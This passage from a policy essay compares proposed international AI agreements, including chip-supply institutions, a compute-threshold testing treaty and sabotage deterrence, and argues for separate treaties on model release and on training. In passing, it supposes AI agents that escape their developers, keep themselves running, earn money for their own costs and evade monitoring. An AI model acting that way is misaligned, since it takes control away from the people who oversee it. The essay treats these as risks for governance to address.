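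The reason to join is access to chips, whose supply is unusually easy to control. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The incentive is weakest for China, which is trying to make its own chips. China might also distrust a certificate from an agency that grew out of a network of institutes in the United States and allied countries, and it could easily see the joint allied project as an attempt to win a race. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage of that project, when China would already have had years to build a rival project. He also accepts that the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

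*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a single treaty to address both risks. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo tests during development, at intervals chosen by government AI safety institutes. If an institute found an unacceptable risk of either loss of control or malicious use, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. It would also require security audits of developers and require hosting companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used. Scholefield and colleagues consider the United States and China essential parties.

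Of the four illustrations, this treaty handles internal deployment best, because its tests begin before a model is finished. Its weakness is its dependence on the tests and the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet certify a model as safe by testing it. They leave the threshold to the safety institutes, and the figures in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed used earlier, one server with eight H100s would reach the lowest figure in under four days and the highest in about 99 years. The lowest threshold would cover universities and small firms in almost every country, so the treaty would need nearly universal membership. The highest would cover a few large companies, but developers could then publish a smaller model without any test, however useful it was to an attacker.

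In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats of sabotage between great powers instead of a training limit. The sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Their measures against terrorists, who are harder to deter, include an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

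Hendrycks and colleagues think securing laboratories against a rival superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers, so they do not aim for it. They argue that publishing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to such a rival, because publication also gives it to terrorists. This is a good reason to make a ban on dangerous releases independent of any deal on training. Two powers that each hold a dangerous model still share an interest in keeping it from everyone else.

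Deterrence is less convincing as protection against an accident. A government may cancel a reckless project because it fears sabotage, but only if its rivals can find out about the project. Agents can also escape from a company that nobody thought was doing anything unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Threatening data centres would not stop that person, but keeping the model from them might. Their strategy therefore separates states from rogue actors, which suits this mix of misuse and loss of control better than separating the two risks.

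They object to voluntary halts because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Without a way to check, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. The objection also applies to the narrower training limit, but less strongly, since inspectors can look for a large run without knowing what the finished model could do.

### One agreement or two

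The main advantage of two agreements is that governments can adopt one without waiting for the other. Suppose an agreement on training and an agreement on release each have an independent 50% chance of success. Governments would then have a 75% chance of getting at least one and a 25% chance of getting both. A single treaty covering everything, with a 40% chance of success, would be more likely to get them both but less likely to get them anything. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate that the choice depends on how valuable one agreement would be without the other. If only one succeeded, it would resemble either the training limit or the release test. Each has serious gaps, but the release test would be well worth having alone because it would prevent something irreversible.

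Separate agreements also make it harder for one unwilling state to block everything. A country that depends on free models might reject the rules on release, but the great powers could still limit training. Withdrawal would do less damage too. Finke includes a right to withdraw from a training limit mainly in case a non-party catches up. A party that left a combined treaty for that reason would also be free to publish models that help people make pathogens, which a non-party catching up does not justify.

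Inspection would also be simpler. Belfield thinks rules on frontier development could focus on five to ten companies, and a small group of inspectors could get to know their data centres well. Checking hosting companies' customers worldwide is a job for a much larger group of national officials. These officials would not need access to a frontier laboratory's secrets, which its government would be reluctant to give them.

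A single treaty has an advantage in bargaining. A training limit alone would hurt the United States more, since American companies would have to stop while Chinese ones caught up. Rules on release alone would hurt China more, because its developers win users by giving models away. Either deal could look unfair to the side that gave up more, but both might accept a package, particularly if it also eased chip controls. Scholefield and colleagues cite research which found that treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement. That favours tying AI rules to the sale of chips and AI services.

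Negotiations over a package can also stall. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments discussed even their incident channel amid mistrust and accusations of AI theft. If every promise depended on settling those accusations, a dispute over copied AI models could delay a ban on publishing help with biological weapons.

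The other arguments for a single treaty, which concern coordination, are harder to dismiss. Two separate bodies might each assume that the other was watching for the rented training run split among 20 companies. They could also miss a small agent that somebody releases to earn money for its own running costs, because one body would have no large training run to inspect and the other might test the model only for help with weapons and pass it. Two agreements would therefore need the same definitions and tests, and one technical agency to collect the reports. With those in place, they would keep most of the practical benefits of a single treaty, and governments could still trade concessions in one agreement for concessions in the other.

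One agreement should cover the release of models, and the other should cover training and internal use. Calling them a misuse treaty and a loss-of-control treaty would encourage each body to ignore the other risk. Testers under the release agreement should check whether a model can spread and keep itself running, and laboratory inspectors should look for government projects built for attack as well as agents that evade monitoring.

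The release agreement could start with two parties, the US and China. Gilad Abiri suggests, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that their next dialogue should cover what developers must do before they release a system. A test that bound only those two countries would provide much of the protection of a near-universal one until others caught up. It would also be modest enough for the present talks. Analysts valued the working groups that came out of the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump fears that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even a government with that fear might accept a short test of the few most dangerous models well before it accepted any limit on training.
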